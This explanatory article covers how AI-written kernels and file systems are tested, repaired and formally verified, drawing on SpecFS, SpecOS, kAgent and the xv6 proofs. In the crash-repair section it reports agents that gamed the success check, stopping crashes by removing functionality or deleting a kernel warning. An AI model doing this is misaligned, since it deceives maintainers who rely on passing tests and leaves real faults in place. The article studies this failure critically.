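The Linux Test Project and xfstests work mainly through system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel, such as a request to open a file. They can therefore also test a new kernel or file system that an agent has written, if it supports enough of the same calls. KUnit runs inside Linux and can test only code that is part of it.

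Syzkaller works from descriptions of the system calls, which specify, for example, that the number returned by `open` can be passed to `read`. It runs a random sequence of calls and records which parts of the kernel they reached. If they reached new code, it keeps the sequence and later makes small changes to it. According to *kAgent* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), syzkaller has reported more than 6,000 Linux crashes that developers later fixed.

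A memory error often does no visible harm at first, so testers build the kernel with detectors. The memory detector KASAN records which bytes a program may use and reports any access to memory the kernel has already freed. The race detector KCSAN briefly pauses one processor at a memory access and checks whether another processor touches the same location without a lock. In the free-list example, the pause makes the gap much longer and the collision easier to catch. Another detector, UBSAN, looks for undefined behaviour. It reported a bug in the driver for Wacom drawing tablets. When a tablet's packet length was zero, the kernel tried to round zero up to a power of two and shifted a number by an invalid number of places.

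None of these detectors checks whether a system call returns the correct result. If `read` returned the wrong part of a file without breaking any memory rule, syzkaller would keep running and report no bug.

An Anthropic experiment on ordinary software suggests how much it helps to tell a model which rules a program should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known logic bugs in SQLite and three libraries that handle images or compression. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow but need not cause a crash. Given only the source code, the model found 11 of the bugs when it reviewed the code, 8 when it tried to write informal correctness proofs, and none when it used fuzzing, which tries large numbers of generated inputs. When the researchers also stated the rule that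 each bug broke, the model found 20 by review, 21 by attempting proofs and 1 by fuzzing.

The later models in the study had memorized most of the bugs disclosed before 2025, which may have helped them in the code reviews. But the reviews also found previously unknown flaws in macOS and the Linux eBPF verifier, which memorization can't explain. The verifier checks whether a small program is safe to run inside the kernel, so an error in its analysis can let an unsafe program through without causing a crash.

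### A file system that loses data when the power fails

Suppose an agent has written a file system that never overwrites a file's contents in place. A file's text is in block 5 of the disk, and the file's record contains a pointer to that block. When the user saves a new version, the file system puts the new text in block 9 and changes the pointer from 5 to 9. That takes two writes, and a power cut can leave the disk with either, both or neither:

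| Writes that reached the disk | Pointer | What the user finds after restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Block 5 | The old text |
| New text only | Block 5 | The old text |
| Pointer only | Block 9 | Whatever block 9 held before |
| Both | Block 9 | The new text |

The agent's code updates the file's pointer before it writes the new text. If the power fails between the two writes, the user loses both versions, because the new text was never written and the file no longer points to block 5, which still holds the old text.

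A functional test saves the new text, reads it back and checks that the two match. The test passes because either both writes finish or the kernel still has the new text in memory. Restarting the machine normally doesn't expose the fault either, since an orderly shutdown completes both writes. The file system could therefore pass every functional test in xfstests and still have the fault.

The fix is to write the text before the pointer. Many drives hold recent writes in a cache and may store them in a different order, so the file system must also command the drive to finish storing the text before the file system sends the pointer. If the agent leaves out that command, the code appears to write in the right order but can still lose the file.

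Suppose a program replaces the text in a file. A crash-consistency tester records every write and every cache-flush command sent to the disk. It builds copies of the disk as a power cut could have left them, starts the file system on each copy and reads the file. Either the old or the new text is acceptable until `fsync`, the call that asks the kernel to store the data safely, has returned. After that, only the new text is correct.

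If a drive may store n writes in any order, a power cut can leave any subset of them on the disk, so there are 2ⁿ possible disk states. Two writes give the four states in the table, but 20 give more than a million. Testers therefore try short sequences of operations or a selection of the possible states, and they can miss a fault that needs a longer sequence.

### Agents that write file systems and kernels

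Liu and colleagues had language models generate SpecFS, a complete file system with 45 modules and about 4,300 lines of C, from a detailed specification. The specification describes what each function requires and guarantees, what each module may assume about the others, and which locks a function must hold. SpecFS's design came from AtomFS, an earlier file system written by hand and proved correct.

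SpecFS passed 690 of 754 xfstests cases. Liu and colleagues attribute the 64 failures to missing features and consider SpecFS as correct as AtomFS. They also judged each module separately, counting it as correct only if it passed the functional tests and they found it logically equivalent to a handwritten version. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, each got all 45 modules right. Gemini got 81.8% right when it was given ordinary descriptions and the code of neighbouring modules instead of the specification.

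The hardest modules were the five that had to work correctly when several programs used them at once. DeepSeek got none of them right without a separate specification of the locks, and four right with one. Automatic checking and repair fixed the fifth.

The models also added ten features from ext4, including a journal. A journal records changes before they are made, so that the file system can finish or discard them after a power cut. But SpecFS keeps its files in memory, runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, and isn't designed for crash consistency. Passing xfstests therefore doesn't show that its journal would protect data after a power cut.

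Some of the same researchers later extended the method to a whole operating system, SpecOS, which agents generated from about 8,000 lines of specification (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *OSFoundry*). It boots and passes all 70 of its functional tests. The agents then added a graphical interface and several optimisations, one of which made the system up to 4.41 times faster. Another gave each processor its own list of free pages. The specification can include the rule that a page must never be on two lists at once, and a reviewing agent checks the code against it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this review is not a machine-checked proof, and a functional test could still pass if two processors broke the rule only rarely.

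They also gave agents 11 Linux bugs to fix. Their system was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. A test judged the fixes for tasks that had one, and a language model judged the rest. If each task counted once, that ratio could be 7 fixes against 4, 9 against 5, or 11 against 6. A difference of three to five tasks is encouraging but doesn't establish how large the advantage is.

One SpecBench task is to write a kernel from scratch in C. As in the other tasks, the held-out tests combine features that the visible ones check separately. For example, a visible test might check that one program can start another, while a held-out test might have the two exchange data and save it to a file. Zhao and colleagues don't list the individual kernel tests or give a separate score for this task.

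SpecBench's kernel task has few tests for its size. The reference solution has about 110,000 lines, with 36 visible tests and 38 held-out ones. That is about one visible test for every 3,000 lines, compared with one for every 33 lines in the JSON parser task. The smaller file-system task, at about 8,000 lines, has 40 visible and 54 held-out tests. A kernel could pass all 74 tests and still have large parts that haven't been thoroughly tested.

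### Agents that repair kernel crashes

Syzkaller finds kernel crashes faster than people can fix them, so researchers have tried using agents to fix them. Syzkaller usually provides a crash report and a reproducer (a program that triggers the crash), but no explanation of what the kernel should have done.

To fix a kernel crash, kAgent, apparently a later version of CrashFixer, first writes several possible explanations and chooses the most plausible. It then writes patches, discards those that don't compile, builds a kernel with the best one and runs the reproducer, a program that triggers the crash. If the kernel still crashes, kAgent revises its explanation or its patch. A crash counts as fixed if the reproducer no longer crashes the kernel. kAgent fixed about 65% of 279 old crashes when Mathai and colleagues told it which file to change, and 54.5% when it had to find the file itself.

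Mathai and colleagues then compared 79 of the successful patches with the developers' own fixes:

| Judgment | Patches |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 26 |
| Right cause, but an imperfect fix | 12 |
| Stopped the crash by changing or removing functionality | 41 |

More than half of the "successful" patches were therefore wrong. One crash report came from a warning that the kernel prints when it reaches a state it shouldn't. Syzkaller treats such warnings as crashes. The agent deleted the warning, whereas the developers had added code to handle the missing case. Some of the agents that repaired LLVM had taken a similar shortcut.

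kAgent did better on the Wacom driver. The developers proposed returning an error as soon as the driver saw a packet length of zero. kAgent put the check in a different function and returned a different error code, but it had found the same cause, and Mathai and colleagues accepted the patch as equivalent.

The agents in that study used Gemini models from 2024 and 2025, and some of the bugs had been public since 2018. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, collected 534 newer bugs and tested three general-purpose agents on them. The agents stopped 74% of the crashes on the first attempt, but a language model judged only about 20% of the patches equivalent to the developers' fixes. To count as equivalent, a patch had to have the same structure and logic as the developers' fix. kAgent's Wacom patch might have failed that test, so the true share of good patches is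 probably higher than 20%. The rate of equivalent patches was up to 25% higher for bugs that developers had fixed before the models' training data ended, which suggests that the models had memorized some of the fixes.

Kernel crashes don't always recur, so Huang and colleagues ran the reproducer 25 times on each patched kernel. If a bad patch leaves a crash that happens in 10% of runs, all 25 runs will pass with probability

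0.9²⁵ ≈ 7%

For a crash that happens in 2% of runs, the chance is 60%. The repeated runs catch most patches that do nothing, but a patch that only makes a race condition rarer can easily pass.

*SoK* (2026) tested newer models on harder bugs. Its 13 setups, including agents based on Claude Fable 5 and Codex 5.6, tried to fix 80 crashes whose first fix developers had needed to revise. Across the 11 setups that received no hint about where to look, 43.5% of the patches changed exactly the same files as the developers' fix, and 14.1% changed exactly the same functions. A patch can be right without matching, as the Wacom example shows. But when the developers had changed several files, no setup found all of them, and the usual mistake was to leave some out. An incomplete patch may stop the crash that the reproducer triggers but leave other routes to the same fault open.

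All three studies compared the agents' patches with fixes that people had already made, and none used acceptance by kernel maintainers as a measure of success. A new bug has no existing fix to compare against. Someone who receives an agent's patch for a new crash can run the reproducer and the regression tests, but Mathai and colleagues warn that tests cover Linux poorly, so a patch that removes a feature may still pass them.

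### Proving a kernel correct

A proof can cover every order in which processors act and every moment at which the power fails, if its rules describe them. The best-known older proof is of seL4, a very small kernel that leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. It shows that the C code does only what a formal specification allows. This is refinement again, with the specification in place of a source program. The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

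In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make such proofs much cheaper, because a model can try again whenever a proof checker rejects its mistakes. Less than a year later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to prove properties of xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The kernel was written by people who did not design it for proofs. The agents wrote the proofs and many of the intermediate specifications, while the two researchers planned the work and took a large part in designing those specifications.

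The project took 102 days, including the development of its proof framework. If both researchers worked on it every day, they spent less than 0.6 person-years, not counting the cost of the agents. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of the kernel, ten times seL4's ratio. The two projects proved different things, so the figures don't show exactly how much human effort was saved, but the reduction is very large.

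The main theorem describes what may appear on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the only output allowed is `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as running out of memory. If the user saves a word to a file and the machine loses power and restarts, a search of the file must be able to find the word. To prove this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to show that the file system stays consistent no matter when the power fails. They could not have proved this for a file system that wrote its pointer before its data, like the one in the earlier example.

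The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on GCC being correct. It still relies on the proof checker Rocq and on a model of the hardware that includes eight processor cores, the disk and power failures. Work on the proof also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official RISC-V processor model on which the hardware model was based.

The theorem restricts which outputs can appear but doesn't guarantee that any will, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can rule this out by running xv6 and typing the command. They haven't proved that every program keeps making progress or that one program can't obtain another's secret data.

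It has also become feasible to prove properties of many pieces of software at once. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains that Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated data to a library and check that nothing crashes. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement that, under certain conditions, the program can't crash, then proved it for the compiled RISC-V code. Rocq checked the proofs, which cover 239 entry points. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version.

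One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer would be unlikely to find it because it tries mostly small inputs, but a proof has to cover every input allowed by the statement being proved.

RBC-Ukraine doesn't report how much work each library took, but proofs for 123 libraries in one project would hardly have been practical at seL4's rate of 20 person-years for one small kernel. The properties proved are also much weaker than seL4's, since a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. Syzkaller has the same limitation. The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time in a simplified model of Linux, so they omit the races, devices and power failures that make kernels hard to test.
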